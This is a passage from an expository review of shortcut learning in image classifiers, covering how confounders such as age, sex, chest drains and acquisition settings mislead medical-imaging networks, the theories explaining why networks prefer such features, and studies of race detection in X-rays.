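The scores are also correct for the training data, where 57% of younger people with the sign have the disease. On a balanced test set, the figure would be 80% for both age groups, so 0.92 is too high and 0.57 too low. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) describe this as a problem of calibration, or how well scores match actual disease rates. Ordinary training calibrates each group to its own disease rate in the training data. Kina and Petersen propose recalibrating every group to the same rate, which would undo the third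 term.

They trained networks to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, selecting images so that the presence of a chest drain agreed with the diagnosis in 75% of cases. One network's AUC was 0.995 on the cases that agreed and 0.23 on those that conflicted. The best predictor in the example above would score 0.96 and 0.64, so the network relied on drains more than would be justified if it could detect the collapsed lung itself with 80% accuracy. It may have detected the lung less accurately than that, or it may have given the drain too much weight. Classifiers built on two foundation models scored higher on the conflicting cases, at 0.57 and 0.64, but the whole test set had only 100 images.

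How strongly a confounder must be linked to the label to cause trouble also depends on how easily the network can recognise the class itself. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ordinary training with methods designed to prevent shortcuts, using test images in which the link was reversed. When the task was to classify digits and the confounder was stroke thickness, these methods had no substantial advantage until the link exceeded 85%. When the task was to detect pleural effusion and the confounder was sex, several did better at 70% to 85%. The networks found effusions harder to recognise than digits, which may explain why a weaker link was enough to mislead them.

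### The image has to reveal the confounder

A confounder matters only to the extent that a classifier can infer it from the image, as with Jones and Glocker's mislabelled groups. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) separate two steps in classifying text, such as clinical notes from several hospitals. The first is inferring the source from the text, and the second is predicting the label from the source.

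Suppose that age agrees with the label in 90% of cases, as in the first example, but that the image reveals age with only 80% accuracy, regardless of diagnosis. Apparent age then matches the label in two situations: when true age matches and the network reads it correctly, or when true age conflicts and the network misreads it. The rate of agreement is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

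The ratio for age falls from 9 to about 2.8, below the sign's 4, so decisions follow the sign again. They would follow age only if the image revealed it more than 87.5% of the time. Images reveal some confounders far more reliably than that. In the pneumonia study, for example, a network could identify the hospital almost without error.

### When the sign settles the label

The argument for using the confounder doesn't apply if the visible sign already determines the label. If the sign is right 99% of the time and the confounder agrees with the label in 90% of cases, a patient with the sign scores 0.999 when the confounder matches the sign and 0.92 when it doesn't. As the sign's accuracy approaches 100%, both scores approach 1, so the confounder makes less difference.

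Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give the example of classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs. The hair is visible and its colour determines the label, so the best predictor does not need the person's sex. Networks often use sex as a shortcut anyway, and explaining why requires looking at how they learn.

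Many medical tasks are different because the label comes from outside the image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* mentions an X-ray whose label is the result of a tumour biopsy. Two X-rays could look the same around the tumour but have different biopsy results. A confounder can then improve the prediction, no matter how well the network reads the image.

### Why a test set from the same source favours the shortcut

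A random split preserves the link between confounder and label, so the predictor with the lowest expected error on the training distribution also has the lowest expected error on the test set. In the first example, a developer comparing the two models on held-out data would measure 90% accuracy for the one that follows age and 80% for the one that follows the sign, and would wrongly choose the first. A larger test set would only make the developer more confident in that choice. Removing the shortcut would lower the score by ten points, so it would look like a mistake.

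Even when the intended rule is perfect, testing a network on new images of the same kind as its training images can't reveal which rule it has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels could each separate the classes perfectly, both in the training images and in new images like them. When the researchers moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

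More training data from the same source can make a network rely more on a spurious feature. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) added small watermarks to Colored MNIST. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but they came in many patterns that a network had to memorise. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied mainly on the digit. With more data, they learned the watermarks and relied less on the digit. This brought them closer to the best predictor for the training data but further from the rule that would work elsewhere.

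### When the link changes after deployment

The predictor from the first example continues to follow age wherever people use it, so its accuracy equals the rate at which age agrees with the diagnosis there. If the classes remain equal and the sign remains 80% accurate, the results are:

| Agreement between age and disease in use | Predictor trained at 90% agreement | Sign alone | Best predictor for that setting |
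|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

The shortcut lowers accuracy only when agreement falls below 80%. In the last row, age is as informative as it was in training, but its link to the label is reversed, so a predictor fitted to the new link would score 90%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes a method that uses this information. It treats predictions from the stable cue as provisional labels and uses them to relearn how the unstable cue relates to the label in the new setting. The method reached 89.2% in the experiment where ordinary training had scored 9.9%.

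Ordinary changes in how a hospital selects patients can alter the link between a note's source and its label. Tan and colleagues describe a site that deliberately collects notes from patients likely to have a history of substance abuse, then switches to notes from routine care. A classifier trained on the earlier notes would recognise the site as well as before, but would predict substance abuse too often because it would still use the site's old rate.

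Müller and Berens trained networks on CheXpert images selected so that sex and pleural effusion were linked in 95% of cases. The AUC was 0.79 on the collection's own test set, 0.79 on a balanced test set and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when the link was reversed. The balanced result alone would not have alerted a developer to the problem, because developers usually don't know what score a network could achieve using only the sign of effusion.

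The link between a confounder and the image can also break. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a photographer's watermark that predicts the label until the photographer changes its design. The paper also describes a stable link, in which a genetic disposition causes both the symptoms used to make a diagnosis and abnormalities in the patient's scans. If genetic testing is too expensive, a classifier that detects the disposition from the scans could be useful, even though the abnormalities do not cause the symptoms.

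There is also evidence against discarding such features by default. Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 collections of tabular data, such as household records, and found that models using every available variable did better than those restricted to likely causes of the outcome, including in new settings. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute this to hidden confounders, which the extra variables help to reveal. In one simulation, the outcome rose with a variable in every setting, but a model given only that variable predicted that the outcome would fall as the variable rose, because the hidden confounder differed between settings. Adding a variable that carried information about the confounder improved the model's predictions in new settings. These results come mostly from tables rather than images, and they don't show that a link as strong as those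 in Colored MNIST would be safe to use if it reversed. They are consistent with the upper rows of the table above, where the link changes little and using the confounder still helps or does no harm.

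## Why networks prefer the confounder even when the true signal would do

Networks often use a person's sex to classify hair colour, even though the visible hair is enough to determine the label. This happens because many rules fit the same training pictures, and because of how training selects one of them.

### How gradient descent finds a rule

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, which start at small random values. The training algorithm, gradient descent, takes a batch of pictures, measures the loss, and works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce that loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the better direction and repeats this with new batches, often many thousands of times. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) compares the process to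 a ball rolling through a landscape whose height is the loss. In a plain bowl the ball always reaches the lowest point, but a neural network's landscape has many valleys, and the ball can settle in one that is not the deepest. The order in which a network learns rules therefore matters. A rule learned early can reduce the loss so much that little slope is left to drive the learning of a better one.

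### Simple features first

Networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers often counted this as a strength because it favours general rules over memorised examples. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also lead networks to ignore a useful but more complex signal. The researchers joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one picture. In one class the digit was a zero and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was a one and the photograph showed a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the photographs did not change accuracy, although one of the four networks could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of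 the time when trained on the photographs alone.

In that experiment the digit was at least as good a cue as the photograph. Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. Small networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on ordinary test data. With the simple feature removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

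In these experiments, one feature was simpler than another if a boundary using it alone needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. Nobody knows how to count such pieces for a bird or a tumour. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. There is still no agreed definition of a simple feature. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several candidates, including features that vary slowly across the input, that a network with few weights can learn, or that someone can already read from an untrained network.

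Murali, Puli and colleagues stress in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics* that not every spurious correlation becomes a shortcut. Conversely, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group is harder for the model to learn than another.

### Predictivity and availability

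*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature instead of defining simplicity. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it. Availability covers whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity alone would justify.

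For their main experiment, they gave every artificial case two hidden numbers: a core feature z<sub>c</sub> and a potential shortcut z<sub>s</sub>. The sign of the core feature matched the label in 90% of cases, and the sign of the shortcut matched it in 90% or fewer. They then embedded both numbers in a list of 100 inputs:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>c</sub> are random unit vectors, and the two α values set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α<sub>s</sub> makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

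After training a network on 3,200 such cases, the researchers tested it on a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of the two features. They measured how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same measure for the statistically best classifier, because the two features were correlated within each class and some use of the shortcut was therefore justified. A result of zero means the network used the shortcut exactly as much as the data justified.

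When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. In one example, their excess reliance on the shortcut was 0.53 out of a maximum of 1. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers. Networks with only linear units, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

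A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gave a matching result. Let μ be the distance of a feature's class averages from zero, measured in units of its spread. In networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear unit that outputs zero for any negative input, the feature with the larger product of amplification α and μ has more influence. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04, so the 85% feature has more influence once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. The analysis relies on approximations and predicts only the direction of the bias, so 1.24 is not a threshold for real networks.

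Larger features in an image can be more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify the pictures. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks rely on them. In the Waterbirds pictures, where the bird was 99% predictive, making the background more predictive lowered the network's accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels. The drop was far larger than it would have been for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each restored some of that accuracy. These changes left the link between background and label in place,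 so the effect came from availability.

### Geometric and statistical skews

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the minimal conditions under which a classifier still relies on the confounder. They studied tasks in which the signal predicts the label perfectly, a linear rule can use it, and the confounder is less predictive. In the simplest version, each example consists of two numbers, a signal that always equals the label and a confounder that usually equals it.

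The analysis depends on the margin, which is the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by the classifier's output. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a safer answer. The maximum-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every training case a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent with the usual loss approaches this classifier if it runs for long enough. In the two-number task, the maximum-margin classifier gives no weight to the confounder, so a correlation in the data is not enough to explain the failure.

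Real pictures differ from this task because some are harder than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to classify handwritten digits with a safe margin grow as the number of digits grows, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. The classifier can save on weights by using the confounder for the many aligned cases and the signal only for the few conflicting ones. They call this a geometric skew. If r is the size of the weights needed for the conflicting cases alone, divided by the size needed for all cases, the weight on the confounder satisfies

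$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \le w_{\text{confounder}} \le \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

when the confounder takes the values +1 and −1. Suppose that the conflicting cases are so few that r is 0.04. The weight on the confounder is then at least 0.6. Reversing the confounder in an aligned case lowers its margin by twice that weight, 1.2, so a case with a margin of 1 ends up at −0.2 and on the wrong side.

The second mechanism, statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every case has about the same influence. If the confounder agrees with the label in a share p of cases, the first step moves its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later steps could shrink the confounder's role, but by then most cases have a low loss, so the steps are tiny. In the two-number task with p = 0.9 and the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the confounder's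 weight settles near 1.1 while the signal's weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. Reducing the ratio of the confounder's weight to the signal's from 0.2 to 0.1 takes about 240 times as much training.

To isolate this effect, they made two copies of each picture, one with an aligned confounder and one with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the aligned copies until there were ten for every conflicting copy. Duplicates add no harder cases, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the confounder. This happened for both digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs to which the team had added coloured lines.

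### Why large margins favour the confounder

Puli and colleagues traced the problem to the preference for large margins itself. In their simulation, each case had 300 inputs: one equalled the label, another was the confounder, which matched the label in 90% of cases and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 cases, so it had fewer weights than examples, and tested it on data in which the confounder matched the label only 10% of the time. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy on new cases was about 90% when the confounder agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

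The classifier had fitted the conflicting training cases by memorising their noise. Because the confounder is a large number, a small weight on it is enough to give the aligned cases a safe margin. That weight alone would misclassify the conflicting cases. But with hundreds of noise inputs, each conflicting case has a nearly unique noise pattern, so small weights on those inputs can correct it with little effect on the other cases. Consider an example with 20,000 training cases, 10 of them conflicting, 10,000 noise inputs, and a confounder ten times the size of the signal. Using the signal alone requires squared weights that add up to 1, while using the confounder and memorising the 10 exceptions requires only about 0.02, so the maximum-margin solution is close to the latter. Puli and colleagues proved that the confounder ends up with more influence than the signal whenever it is large enough,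 the conflicting cases are few enough, and there are enough noise inputs to memorise them.

Requiring every case to have the same margin would prevent this. A rule based on the signal can easily meet that requirement, but a rule based on the confounder gives aligned cases larger margins than conflicting ones. Puli and colleagues proved that in their simulated task, with more cases than inputs, only a rule based on the signal gives equal margins. They designed losses that stop rewarding a margin once it passes a target, and these reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. This result supports the account indirectly, since the losses may have helped for other reasons.

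### A network learning the wrong feature first

The results on skews and margins describe linear classifiers, or the end point of training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed a nonlinear network from its random start. Each case is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label follows the XOR ("exclusive or") rule: it is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the confounder, which equals the label except in a share λ of cases, the conflicting ones. The remaining numbers are noise.

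The network has two layers of weights. Each unit in the middle adds up its weighted inputs, replaces the total with zero if it is negative, and passes the result on through an outgoing weight. Gradient descent adjusts both layers together, using fresh cases at every step.

At first, some units push the prediction the wrong way because their confounder weight and outgoing weight have opposite signs. Training corrects these signs in a very short opening phase. After that, each weight grows faster as the other gets larger, so the confounder's influence grows exponentially. The weights for the XOR signal also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs, because the signal shows up only in the combination of two inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that push is about 100 times smaller. By the end of this growth phase, the network's prediction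 matches the confounder in almost every case.

The next phase takes up most of training. In the loss they used, a case with margin m influences the next step in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Under logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by a factor that is 0.5 at a margin of zero and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. As the confounder's weights grow, the examples where the confounder agrees with the label reach large margins and nearly stop contributing to the gradient. These examples make up almost the whole dataset and also contain the XOR signal, so the weights for that signal lose most of the gradient that was making them grow. The confounder's weights also grow more slowly, but they don't shrink.

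LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the aligned majority and to 0 on the conflicting minority. This happens even with roughly as many examples as a network needs to learn XOR without a confounder.

The proof requires the minority's share λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the share must approach zero as the number of inputs d grows. The theorem therefore does not cover datasets in which a fixed share of cases, such as 5% or 10%, conflict. Only the second phase needs this assumption, and the confounder still dominates early in training when the share is fixed.

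It is less certain what happens later in training when the minority's share of the data is fixed. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the confounder's weights grew, then shrank, and some units learned the XOR signal. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, with some units responding to the signal and others still responding to the confounder. This would help explain why retraining only the last layer can work.

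For a simplified model of a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived how long the signal takes to overtake the confounder. If the signal's weight starts at 0.001, the formula gives these times, in units of steps multiplied by step size:

| Conflicting share λ | Time until the signal overtakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 18 |
| 1% | about 84 |
| 0.1% | about 570 |

The times grow without limit as the minority shrinks to zero, in line with the theorem. They don't account for the interaction between units, so they indicate a trend, but a developer can't use them to decide how long to train.

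### How strong the confounder has to be

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which a network learns the confounder first:

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

Here β<sup>s</sup> is the strength of the confounder's features and β<sup>c</sup> the strength of the signal. α is the share of aligned cases in the whole dataset, not the amplification in the experiment by Hermann and colleagues. The factor 2α − 1, which also appeared in the first training step described by Nagarajan and colleagues, is zero when aligned and conflicting cases are equally common.

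| Aligned cases | 2α − 1 | The confounder must be stronger than the signal by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 99.5% | 0.99 | 1.01 |

When 90% of cases are aligned, a network will prefer the confounder even if it is only slightly easier to learn than the signal, but at 60% the confounder would have to be far easier. The last row matches a version of the coloured digits from Fazla and Hashemi's experiments.

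When the condition holds, the average network for an initial period classifies every aligned case correctly and every conflicting case incorrectly. The theorem covers only this period. Its proof applies to very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training, a common simplification that LaBonte and Muthukumar avoided. Fazla and Hashemi also chose not to define strength, so nobody can measure β<sup>s</sup> and β<sup>c</sup> in an X-ray dataset and check the inequality before training. The condition is most useful for showing how quickly the required advantage shrinks as a dataset becomes more lopsided.

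They did observe the predicted order in a real network. Every few passes through the Waterbirds training set, they showed a ResNet-50 whole pictures of landbirds on land, then only the birds, then only the backgrounds. Its response to the backgrounds approached its final level much sooner than its response to the birds did.

### More data can remove one shortcut and add another

Marty and colleagues explain feature choice by compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N pictures that they already have. You could send a rule for working out the labels, plus corrections wherever the rule is uncertain or wrong. The total length of the message is

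$$\text{bits to describe the rule} + N \times \text{average bits of correction per label}$$

A simple rule has a short description, but the corrections for its errors add up as the number of images grows. A complex, accurate rule takes longer to describe but needs few corrections. The description-length account predicts that a network learns whichever rule gives the shortest total message, counting both the rule and its corrections, for the amount of data it has.

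Suppose that colour predicts a digit's class 75% of the time and the digit's shape predicts it perfectly. Correcting the colour rule's errors takes about 0.81 bits per label. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, then the colour rule and its corrections together take fewer bits until there are about 2,500 pictures, after which the shape rule takes fewer.

When the true signal is imperfect, more data can also move a network from the signal to a confounder. If 15% of the labels are wrong, the shape rule needs about 0.61 bits of correction per label, however many pictures there are. With enough pictures, a complicated confounder that removes those corrections will save more bits than it takes to describe. There may therefore be a middle range of dataset sizes in which a network relies mainly on the signal, while it uses a simple shortcut on smaller datasets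 and a complex one on larger datasets.

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on coloured digits, with the same two classes as Colored MNIST. In the first test, the labels were correct and colour matched them 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images followed colour, and those trained on more followed shape. The second test was the watermark experiment mentioned earlier, in which networks switched from shape to watermarks as the training data grew. There, 15% of the labels were wrong, and colour alone did not predict the label because the link between them was reversed in half of the images. The watermark showed which version of the link applied, so watermark and colour together predicted the label exactly, but there were 50 watermark patterns to learn for each version.

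The researchers estimated how many bits a rule takes to describe by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measuring the extra loss the networks accumulated before learning it. They then predicted the dataset size at which a network trained on all the features would switch from relying on one to relying on another. Across many settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to shape with less data when the colour cue was noisier, and needed more data to switch away from watermarks when the set of watermarks was larger. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicted, because networks near the switching point used both features.

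The close match is partly to be expected, because the predictions came from training similar networks on one feature at a time. It shows that how fast a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when it can use either. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, because the estimates require training from scratch at many dataset sizes.

The compression account also leaves out training time. Paren studied features based on parity, in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd or even number of ones (XOR is the smallest case). With a fixed number of training steps, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, sometimes did worse when trained on more distinct examples. Their accuracy was low even on the training data, so they had not finished learning. Increasing the training steps in line with the data weakened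 the effect but did not eliminate it. Transformers also had more trouble with complex features than simpler networks did, but handled noise better. The two kinds of network differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause of these differences.

### Where the accounts agree, and what they were tested on

| Account | Why the confounder wins | Data used to test it |
|---|---|---|
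| Shah and colleagues | Its boundary is simpler | Artificial data, digits joined to photographs |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | It saves on weights, and early steps absorb it | Digits and small photographs with added colours or lines |
| Puli and colleagues | It allows large margins with small weights | Simulated data; the remedy also on standard image and language tasks |
| Hermann and colleagues | It is easier to extract | Simulated data, drawn shapes, Waterbirds, celebrity faces |
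| LaBonte and Muthukumar | It grows first and then slows the signal | Simulated data |
| Fazla and Hashemi | It is strong and most cases are aligned | Waterbirds for the order of learning |
| Marty and colleagues | It gives the shorter description | Coloured digits |

On all these accounts, a network can still rely on the confounder when the true signal is perfectly predictive, provided the confounder is easier to use and conflicting cases are rare. On several of them, though for different reasons, only the conflicting cases can correct the rule. A handful of exceptions is easy to memorise, adds little to the loss and justifies few extra bits of description.

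Hermann and colleagues proved that their linear networks have no bias towards available features, so in their setting the bias requires nonlinear units. The classifier that failed in the simulation by Puli and colleagues was linear, but its failure depended on memorising the noise in a finite training set. The proof averages over an unlimited supply of data, which leaves no individual cases to memorise, so the two results are compatible.

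The accounts also differ on whether more training would help. Under the maximum-margin argument, a network keeps relying on the confounder however long it trains. Reliance caused by statistical skew fades, but extremely slowly. In the XOR network, the outcome appears to depend on whether the minority keeps a fixed share of the data. A developer whose network relies on a confounder therefore can't tell from the theory alone whether to train for longer, collect more pictures or change the loss.

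None of these studies tested its explanation on medical images. The coloured digits, the XOR data and the linear simulations are toy problems in which the researchers knew which feature was the signal. Waterbirds is also synthetic, and researchers could measure the responses to bird and background separately because the two are cleanly divided in the images. A chest X-ray has no equivalent division, since age and disease can alter the same tissue.

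## How age, sex and race show up in medical images

A confounder can mislead a classifier only if the image reveals it, and medical images reveal a lot about the patient. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that predicted age, sex and even smoking status from retinal photographs.

Anatomy is an obvious explanation for why age and sex show up in medical images. Hearts, for example, change with age and differ between men and women. Race is harder to explain, because radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan.

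### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya and colleagues used nine datasets, including three collections of more than 220,000 chest X-rays each: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. They trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using only Asian, Black and White patients.

Neural networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 within a single dataset and 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on a different one. For chest CT scans, the AUC was 0.96 within a dataset and 0.87 to 0.90 on two others. It was 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

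The researchers then looked for a simpler attribute that might stand in for race. They trained models on recorded facts about the patients, without the images:

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

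None of these predicted race as well as the chest X-rays did. Bone density was another possible explanation, because earlier studies had reported average differences between Black and White patients. Clipping the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, still left the AUC at 0.94 to 0.96. The AUC was also about 0.94 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital also predicted race well.

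These tests rule out less than they seem to. Disease labels record only whether a finding is present, while an X-ray also shows its severity and much else that no label covers. The team could not check how much bone remained visible after clipping. When they trained a network on a dataset with equal disease distribution across groups, its AUC was only 0.75. Equalising a dataset usually means discarding images, so the drop might come from a smaller training set, but it might also mean that disease contributed more than the labels alone suggested.

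### Race in degraded images

Gichoya and colleagues found no single visible feature whose removal made race impossible to predict. In most cases, the network could predict race from one ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole. Covering the regions that seemed most important to the network lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

Networks could still predict race well from X-rays put through a high-pass filter, which keeps fine texture and removes broad shapes, even when the radiologists on the team could not recognise the filtered images as X-rays. The networks also did well when a low-pass filter removed the fine texture, until the blurring became severe. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and predictions were still better than chance at 4 by 4. Adding noise to the images reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

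Brightness alone carries some information about race. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the structure of each image and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. They could still predict race from these counts.

The results from degraded images make it unlikely that the signal comes from a single anatomical landmark, but they don't show whether it comes from the patient's body or the machine. Tissue, exposure and image processing all affect brightness throughout the image, so any of them could produce a signal spread across it.

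### Heart videos and borrowed signals

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found a much weaker race signal in echocardiograms, ultrasound videos of the heart. They used 433,469 videos from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. A network trained at Stanford recognised sex with an AUC of 0.93 on new Stanford videos and 0.85 on Cedars-Sinai videos. Its age estimates were off by about seven years at Stanford and nine at Cedars-Sinai. For race, its AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. Networks trained on one standard view at Cedars-Sinai reached AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

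The team suspected that even this modest performance depended on other attributes, so they built training sets of equal size in which the link between race and sex varied. The sets ranged from one where half the White patients and half the others were men to one where all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with age, splitting patients at 65.

As the link grew stronger, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to up to 0.85, about the same as for age or sex. This could happen only if the test videos carried the same link, since a network that detected only sex would score about 0.5 for race on a balanced test set. In the opposite experiment, linking race to the labels had little effect. The AUC stayed at 0.81 to 0.83 for sex and 0.80 to 0.84 for age, evidently because race was too hard to detect to be a useful shortcut.

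This shows that a confounder can make a network appear to recognise race, but not that sex did so in the original data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so predicting race from sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.52. Matching the patients by sex lowered the AUC for White race from 0.59 to 0.57. Illness is a more plausible explanation, because a model given only the patients' other diagnoses, such as diabetes and kidney disease, reached an AUC of 0.62, about as high as the networks trained on Cedars-Sinai videos.

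Could many small cues add up to the much higher scores on X-rays? Suppose that each cue has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in two groups, that the cues are independent within each group, and that the averages for cue i differ by d<sub>i</sub> times the spread. The best combination of n cues then has

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}{2}}\right)$$

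where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Five cues that each have an AUC of 0.61, like the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR, would together reach 0.73, close to the best result for a single heart view. Reaching 0.98 would take about 54. Real cues overlap, which would raise the number further, so a handful of weak confounders could explain the heart videos but not the X-rays. The X-rays must contain either stronger cues or a great many weak ones.

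### How staff take the X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues argued that local imaging habits were unlikely to explain how the networks predicted race, because the networks also worked at other hospitals. They also presumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged all patients in the same way, regardless of race. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that the way staff take an X-ray does affect predictions of race. Correcting for these factors also made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in some groups. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) describe the X-ray view as a major contributor to Lotter's results, so they excluded side views from their own data.

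X-ray views differ between racial and ethnic groups. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) tabulates one collection in which the beam passed from front to back in 75.9% of X-rays of White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. Staff often use this view for people too ill to stand. The differences are small, and a rule that guessed "White" for every front-to-back image would separate White from Black patients with an AUC of only 0.54. The view could still shift a classifier's scores a great deal without making them much more accurate, and exposure or image processing could add further cues.

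The same study generated altered X-rays to show what a race classifier responded to. The classifier predicted a higher probability that the patient was Black when the collarbones were lower relative to the tops of the lungs. Where the collarbones appear in an X-ray depends on posture and the angle of the beam as well as anatomy.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RadDiff* that the signal is mainly not biological. They trained a classifier to predict race using 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and it was right about 75% of the time. They then took images it had labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence and used a system of vision and language models to describe how the two sets differed. The White set had more implanted ports for delivering drugs and more breathing tubes at a particular height. The system described the images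 as normal in seven of its top ten descriptions of the Asian set and in none of those for the White set.

That evidence is suggestive at best. The system's first answer was correct for only 47% of the image pairs in the team's own benchmark. It describes differences in radiology terms, so it would readily name a tube but probably not a slight change in brightness. A difference between two sets of images is also not necessarily the one that the classifier used. Abnormalities can't be the whole explanation either, because the networks of Gichoya and colleagues recognised race well even when there was no disease to see.

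Acquisition clearly contributes to the race signal in chest X-rays, but none of these studies shows that most of the signal comes from it. A model's good performance at other hospitals doesn't rule this out, because American hospitals may acquire images in similar ways.

### Anatomy and equipment in brain scans

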